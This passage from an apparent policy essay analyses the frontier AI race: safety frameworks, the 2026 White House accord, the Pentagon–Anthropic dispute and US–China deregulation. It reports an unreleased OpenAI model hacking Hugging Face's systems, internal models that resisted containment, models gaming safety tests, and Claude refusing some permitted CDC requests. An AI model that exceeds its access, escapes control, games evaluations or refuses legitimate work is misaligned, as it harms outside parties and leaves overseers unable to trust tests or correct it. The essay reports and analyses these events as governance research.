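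Competition may not fully explain why Anthropic rewrote its policy. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and reckless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a race it expected. It also had technical reasons for the rewrite. It had come to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, and two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A company without competitors would have had the same trouble with its tests, but probably less reason to make its strictest safeguards depend on what others did.

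Critics took the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Anthropic now promises less about when it will stop, but it has committed to disclose more. It must publish regular Risk Reports on its models, seek outside review of them, and grade its progress against public safety goals.

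### Pauses and warnings

OpenAI faced an expensive test of its own framework in August 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, another model it was preparing.

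OpenAI did slow down after the Hugging Face breach, which shows that it does not always put speed first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold. It also stopped much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity until it could meet a tougher security standard. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that new monitoring of the company's models added about 20% in computing overhead.

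But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework just as its models reached the strictest thresholds. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release. The changes did not necessarily weaken the framework. Axios notes that most of the old text dated from 2023, when such models were hypothetical, and that OpenAI was adding safeguards earlier in development. However, OpenAI wanted to release Astra and also decided what would make the release safe enough.

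Some reports suggest that OpenAI had been less careful before the breach. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). More seriously, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

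The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He did not say in that statement what executives had done with the warnings.

If the Times is right, warnings came before harm, which is close to what critics of the race predict. But the executives' motive is unclear. They may have ignored the warnings to keep up with Anthropic and Google, or they may have thought the warnings exaggerated, or not cared enough. Blaming competition would require evidence such as a memo comparing a rival's release date with the time needed for a fix.

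On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

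These fears are about models the companies had not released, so they are not evidence of a hasty release. They may even be evidence of restraint, since a company indifferent to safety could have sold the models already. But a company can race without releasing anything, because an internal model can help it build the next one. An internal model can also cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

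Bengio and colleagues find that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testing can therefore be poor even when a developer is not rushing, though haste leaves less time to solve the problem.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the US government and the industry responded to the run of incidents with a joint text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

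1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

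The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged because it does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory but would not change companies' reasons to hurry.

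Gan also finds that racing companies would offset some of the safety gains from audits by moving faster. In the model, a company speeds up until the extra danger outweighs the commercial gain, and better safety work makes speed less dangerous. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and companies kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But companies would raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%.

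Gan's main point is that checking how safely a company works is different from limiting its speed. This point does not depend on the model's assumed inputs, although the percentages do. The argument is weaker in that the model leaves out audits that hold up a release, which would slow a company down. The accord's four layers do not clearly require a release to wait for an auditor's approval, so much depends on how boards use the findings. The accord also does not require companies to publish the results, although publication would let customers and rivals see who was falling short.

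Supporters think the accord solves a different problem. Trump presented it as proof that an industry divided over safety can govern itself, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that safety and innovation do not conflict because "safety is how trust is earned". If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to do the audits well, and limiting the speed of development would delay useful products for little benefit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has called for slower frontier development, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

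Gan's own figures partly support the case for the accord. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 10% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%, even though the companies would race faster. An agreement can therefore make the race less dangerous without stopping it, provided it leads companies to do much more safety work, but the accord sets no minimum for that work.

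### When caution pays

Companies have sometimes held back even when no rule required their rivals to do the same. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend.

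Anthropic gave up sales by restricting a model that many customers would have bought. This is evidence against the claim that competition always forces a quick release, but it also fits Armstrong's model well, because a company that is months ahead can wait without being overtaken. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited if OpenAI had been about to release an equally capable model.

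Leading companies have also given outsiders access to their work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access could expose company secrets, so it counts as safety effort that grew while competition was intense. But public pressure may have caused these steps, which came after an accord that called for outside auditors and a summer of embarrassing incidents.

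Competition may even increase safety effort when customers suffer from a product's failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can pay for further safety training before it competes for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, raise a firm's costs through lost reputation or fines.

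In Tsoy's model, safety work makes a firm more competitive because preventing accidents lowers its costs. Suppose two firms sell partly interchangeable products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and each has costs of 0.4 per unit, where 1 is the most that any customer would pay. If one firm cuts its costs to 0.3 by preventing accidents, its profit rises by 49% under Tsoy's formula, before it pays for the safety work and any fixed fee. Its rival's profit falls by 11%. The firm ignores its rival's loss, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the two firms' combined profit.

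The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety training helps every firm that uses the model, but the provider has to bargain for its share of the benefit and may not get enough to justify the cost. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest less than would maximize either the industry's profit or a measure of welfare that includes consumers. A legal safety minimum raises investment in the model, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

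OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers in this sense, so the more encouraging result applies mainly to their business customers. Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, so it does not show what happens when providers race each other, and it covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. A travel agency's customers will notice a chatbot that gives bad advice, and may book elsewhere. They are much less likely to notice that the model behind it could help someone attack a power grid, so they give the provider little commercial reason to prevent that.

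## How military buyers set terms for AI companies

The travel agencies in Tsoy's model bargain with an AI provider over price. A defence ministry bargains over both price and how it may use the AI, and it can often get the terms it wants because it has several suppliers to choose from.

Armed forces have to buy general-purpose AI because companies now build the best of it. In the Cold War, by contrast, military contracts paid for much of the early work on semiconductors, GPS and the internet, as Bego (2026) notes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. Bego cites an estimate that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its 3 million staff secure access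 to generative AI, including models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

If a supplier forbids a certain use of its model, a military buyer can give the work to a rival whose model is nearly as good and comes without the restriction. The first supplier then loses the contract without preventing the use. Suppliers can foresee this, so each has a reason to drop the restriction before it loses business, even though the buyer would have no alternative if they all kept it. Companies face the same incentive in a race on safety, but there they give up time for testing a model rather than control over how customers use it.

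### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

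In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government use a company's AI for every purpose the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. Rosen reports in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that Hegseth aimed to outpace China and told the department in the same memorandum to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (models not always doing what people intend). Evidence that competition reduces safety effort is usually indirect, but here a major buyer stated the trade-off between speed and safety in writing.

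Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a company that endangered national security would not also be essential to it.

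Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that xAI had also made a deal to run its Grok chatbot on the classified cloud. The Pentagon has continued to widen its choice of models since then. In July, Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users and that officials planned to add new models.

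The Pentagon quickly found a replacement, but the threat to switch did not make Anthropic give way. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, which mattered little to a company that had raised $30 billion that same month. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous. In a March order temporarily blocking the measures, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a company using Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have served as a defence contractor. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

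Government lawyers later described the designation more narrowly. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* lists their assurances in court, including that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But the threat had been public for weeks by then, and other suppliers had seen it. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can take its business elsewhere but can't tell thousands of other companies to do the same.

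The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* argues that OpenAI and Google should have insisted on the same limits as Anthropic, because a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with far fewer options. It adds that xAI probably would not have joined them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

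### What OpenAI's contract permits

OpenAI says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third on automated decisions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists these limits alongside extracts from the contract, but the wording of the limits differs from that of the extracts.

| Subject | OpenAI's stated limit | Contract language |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
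| Surveillance | No use "for mass domestic surveillance" | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information"; since 2 March, no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Automated decisions | No use for "high-stakes automated decisions" | No use for high-stakes decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" |

*OpenAI's limits and the contract extracts it published.*

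The stated limit on autonomous weapons has no exceptions, but the contract applies it only where another rule requires human control. The main US rule on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, concludes that the contract language therefore does not prohibit any autonomous weapons that the law allows.

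Amodei's example of surveillance was a government that buys commercial data about its citizens and analyses it with AI. This is mostly legal in the United States, but it used to be of limited value because nobody could read that much material. The first version of OpenAI's contract did not clearly rule it out. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence covering the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

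OpenAI therefore won a real concession after signing, but a gap remains because the new wording prohibits only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Astral Codex Ten explains that US agencies may lawfully keep data about Americans that they pick up while looking for foreign targets, and may later search it for a particular person.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the opening sentence permits "all lawful purposes" and refers to "applicable law" without a date. The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

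OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the contract. It runs the models on its own cloud system with its own safety software, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the military. It can also run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden uses. Anthropic had much less control over its military models. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and its limits were written in the contract but not enforced by software. OpenAI would therefore be more likely than Anthropic to notice if the Pentagon broke the rules.

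How much that is worth depends on whether OpenAI may block a lawful use that crosses its own limits. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software, but it has not published the clause that grants this. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which the contract does not cover. The Decoder and Astral Codex Ten object that a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a data link, much as a human pilot does.

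If the Pentagon breaks the contract, OpenAI can terminate it. After what happened to Anthropic, though, a supplier may hesitate to do that.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, argues that critics who distrust the government's reading of the law have little reason to trust it to honour Anthropic's contractual limits either. The Decoder replies that an explicit ban leaves less to interpret than a promise to follow the law. Both can be right, because clear wording makes a breach easier to recognise, but somebody outside the Pentagon still has to find out about it.

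### Two courts, two laws

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Pentagon based the supply-chain designation on two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on purchases for national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
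| Other measures in the case | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, 2–1 |

*The two rulings on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.*

Section 3252 lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's only justification for using it was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government offered no evidence that it could.

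Judge Rita Lin found that this left only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused the statute. Michael hurt the government's case by still negotiating with Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, when he wrote, "I think we are very close here".

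In her order, Lin called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and did not require it to buy Claude. The Pentagon therefore kept its ordinary power as a customer, which puts pressure on suppliers to accept its terms.

The appeals court in Washington considered only the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September it upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, on the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority thought it reasonable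 to exclude a company that refused to allow certain uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

Katsas's concern is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, because a model can also refuse a task if its developer trained it to, without anyone at the company intervening at the time. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the government feared undisclosed restrictions of this kind. In a mild precedent from 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The California record contains no sign of malice, but an officer who needs an answer immediately may not care why the model refused.

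Both rulings could stand where they concern different laws, but they contradict each other on whether the government retaliated. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's order blocks the wider bans on federal agencies and contractors. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight that order.

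On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the September ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

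If the September ruling stands, a supplier that insists on limits risks more than losing a contract. A company might then accept an any-lawful-use clause even when no rival could replace its model.

### Who should decide how armed forces use AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this rhetoric is that voters can remove a president who misuses military power but not the head of an AI company. A company's rule may also apply in a situation that nobody foresaw when writing it months earlier. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. An officer under missile attack could hardly be expected to do that.

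Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell its product for two purposes, which any business may do.

Hegseth's objection to a veto by AI companies is more convincing when more suppliers refuse. If one of four refuses, the government can still use the other three, but if all four refuse, they have together made a decision about national defence. The joint refusal that The Decoder recommends would have protected the companies' limits best, but it would also have come closest to such a veto.

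Supporters of company limits reply that "any lawful use" offers little protection when the law has gaps. Congress has not passed a statute specifically on autonomous weapons, and surveillance rules allow analysis of most purchased data. The government can answer that Congress should fill the gaps, since lawmakers, unlike AI companies, are accountable for their choices. Rosen, of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, partly agrees. She argues that contracts are a poor substitute for legislation because companies negotiate them in private and under time pressure. Neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's forbids mass surveillance of foreigners, who had no representative in the talks. But Congress may take years to act, and until it does, a company's limit is often the only one available.

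Anthropic also argued that it knew where its model was unreliable. Amodei told the Pentagon that, judging by Claude's training and tests, the model was not safe enough for lethal autonomous warfare, though he does not object to autonomous weapons in principle. The Pentagon does its own tests on each Claude model before approving it, and it understands combat far better than Anthropic does. However, Justice Department lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it is at least as good a reason to listen when a developer warns that its own product will fail.

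The argument from expertise is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Although Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, its main worry was that AI would make mass surveillance practical. A more reliable model would increase that risk. Whether a government should have such a power is a question about rights, on which an AI developer has no special authority.

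### More money and more suppliers

Investors have made military work more attractive to technology companies. Bego reports estimates that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Private defence investment of all kinds exceeded $48 billion that year. In the European Union, venture-backed investment in dual-use AI grew by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, though from a low base. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all European NATO members combined.

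EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, almost twice as much as a decade earlier, and a growing share goes to new technology. Several of Europe's most valuable start-ups, such as Germany's Helsing and Portugal's Tekever, now work mainly on military AI. Bego expects this growth to help smaller countries build their own AI industries, but calls such projections speculative.

New suppliers should strengthen military buyers' position, but mainly in the markets those suppliers enter. A ministry buying drone software has far more choice than it did five years ago. This does not help it replace a frontier model, because frontier development remains concentrated in the United States and China. Unlike Anthropic, the new companies sell mainly to armed forces, so refusing a military use could put them out of business.

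Some of the largest AI companies relaxed their rules on military work long before Hegseth's memorandum. OpenAI originally prohibited military uses but began to allow them in 2024. After staff protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini was available on GenAI.mil.

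Google dropped its limit although no official had publicly threatened it with a ban, so a company may drop a limit without direct pressure from a buyer. Google cited rivalry between states, but it also stood to gain from defence contracts, and its public explanation is not enough to establish which mattered more.

OpenAI has also moved closer to weapons work. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon selected it in early 2026 as part of a team in a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, a use the company says its policies allow. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also entered, although Musk has long opposed new "tools for killing people".

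### Chinese companies and the People's Liberation Army

China's government has a policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian companies and research into military work. Bego writes that Beijing sees new technology companies as vital to getting AI into its armed forces. In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined AI contract notices from the People's Liberation Army. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with military ties were still the leading suppliers, but many private companies also won contracts. The notices leave out secret contracts and do not show how well the products work.

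The PLA can also use AI from companies that never agreed to supply it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had adapted Meta's Llama model, which anyone can download, for military purposes. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. Limits on use are weakest when a company releases its model for download.

Rosen reports that commentators close to the Chinese state took the Anthropic dispute as proof that military-civil fusion gives China an advantage. They have an obvious interest in saying so. No Chinese company has had a comparable public fight with the PLA, but this is weak evidence that Chinese developers are content with how the military uses their models, because objecting in public would be much riskier there.

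Many Americans fear that their armed forces will fall behind if American companies can refuse military work while Chinese ones cannot. This fear does not depend on whether Chinese military AI is better. It gives US officials a reason to demand unrestricted access to companies' AI, and companies a patriotic reason to grant it.

### When armed forces depend on their suppliers

Suppliers gain power over a military buyer once the buyer has built their products into its work. Hegseth said the United States would replace Anthropic with "a better and more patriotic service", but allowed up to six months for the transition. According to reports that Rosen cites, the Pentagon was relying heavily on Claude in the war with Iran. Replacing software that people were using in combat took much longer than signing a contract with OpenAI, which the Pentagon could do in a day.

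A better model gives a supplier even more influence. In April, two months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Claude Mythos Preview. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. The government apparently found the model's hacking abilities too useful to ignore, whatever it thought of the company. A supplier can keep its limits on use as long as the buyer has no good substitute, but rivals may catch up within months.

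Allied governments have less influence over American suppliers than the Pentagon does, and a decision in Washington can disrupt allied forces too. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through the American software company Palantir. When the Pentagon issued its designation, Rosen warned that NATO members with Claude in shared systems did not know whether they could keep using it, when they might have to remove it, or who would pay.

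## How rivalry between states affects AI regulation

The United States and China each have to guess what the other plans to do with its AI, whereas allied governments can ask Washington directly. If both err on the side of caution, each prepares for a threat that may not exist. Several features of AI worsen this problem, which is known as the security dilemma.

### Why each side prepares for the worst

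AI capabilities are much harder to measure than the bombers and missile silos that satellites could count during the Cold War. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and frequently wrong. A foreign intelligence service trying to assess a secret model has even less evidence. Two governments may each conclude that they are stronger and enter a confrontation expecting to win, though one may already have suffered a cyberattack without noticing it.

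A country that trains a model to find flaws in its own power grid, so that engineers can repair them, can use the same model to find flaws in a rival's grid. Outsiders cannot tell which use the government intends, and the government may change its mind.

Uncertainty about how long a lead in AI will last adds to the pressure, because cautious planners allow for both a short lead and a permanent one. If leads last only months, a government that is ahead has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears. Governments that are behind have a reason to fear any delay if a lead could become permanent. This might happen through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, so that a small head start grows quickly.

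Suppose China builds more computing centres for commercial reasons. American officials cannot rule out a military purpose, so they fund a larger programme and restrict chip sales to China. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back and put more money into domestic chips and military AI, which seems to confirm what the Americans feared. Neither government wanted a conflict, and each can defend its actions as precautions.

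Both sides have some reasons to worry less about falling behind in AI. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think any lead would be temporary because spies would soon steal the breakthrough. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its missiles with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can probably afford to be second in AI. But its leaders must also believe the arsenal is secure, because a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make them quick to fire in a crisis.

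### Safety rules as a gift to the rival

Governments that fear falling behind a rival see a greater disadvantage in safety rules. If a rule delays a model by three months, a country without a rival loses only three months of the model's benefits. Officials who believe a rival will keep working during the delay also count the rival's gain, so they start to see the rule as helping the other side.

American politicians often argue that regulating AI would hold the country back in its race with China. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In January 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI and issued Executive Order 14179, which aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The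 same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model at low cost. David Sacks, the White House adviser, took this as proof that Trump was right to cancel the earlier order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but Congress did not enact it.

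AI companies also cite rivalry with China to argue for lighter rules. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that rules set by US states could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces the argument back to the mid-2010s. Opponents used it against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Companies benefit from lighter rules whether or not China is a threat, so their warnings are weak evidence of one, though they may still be correct.

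Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, sees a narrower version of the same pattern in China. In its 2023 rules for generative AI, China dropped a plan to license every service in advance, and Reuters reported that the government wanted to support the industry. But China kept security assessments and strict controls on political content. Chinese officials do not debate such changes in public, so scholars have to infer their motives from speeches and differences between drafts.

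### The three premises behind deregulation

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety oversight to win the race. Abiri argues that this policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and getting ahead without those rules makes a country safer.

Against the idea of a lasting lead, Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models.

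| Test | US lead at first | US lead about a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, in which people choose between two models' answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

*Lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one, from figures in Abiri.*

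China caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. According to Abiri, this happened because developers publish many models openly, researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and costs fall quickly. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one that cost its American competitors roughly $100 million, though its total development costs were probably much higher.

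The table somewhat overstates the change, because two models that both score close to the maximum on a test cannot have scores that are far apart. Past catching-up is also weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months might be decisive. Abiri's evidence is therefore good for AI that improves steadily but much weaker for AI that speeds up its own development, the case that most worries advocates of racing.

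Most of Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies down comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms gave the regulator more resources and fixed deadlines. These examples show that good regulation can be much faster than bad regulation, but not how it compares with no regulation. Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets, rather than AI, in which 57% of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help the market grow.

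According to Abiri, China's mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months in 2023, but most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once regulators had standardised the paperwork. This undermines the claim that Chinese companies race without rules. It also shows that a new rule can delay a company by six months, which may be longer than its lead over competitors. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

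Abiri argues that speed without safeguards does not make a country safer, because looser rules remove protections the country itself needs. In the near term, the main dangers are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. Later, AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually companies might build systems that nobody can control. A government that gives up safeguards accepts "permanent risks for temporary benefits", because rivals soon acquire the same abilities.

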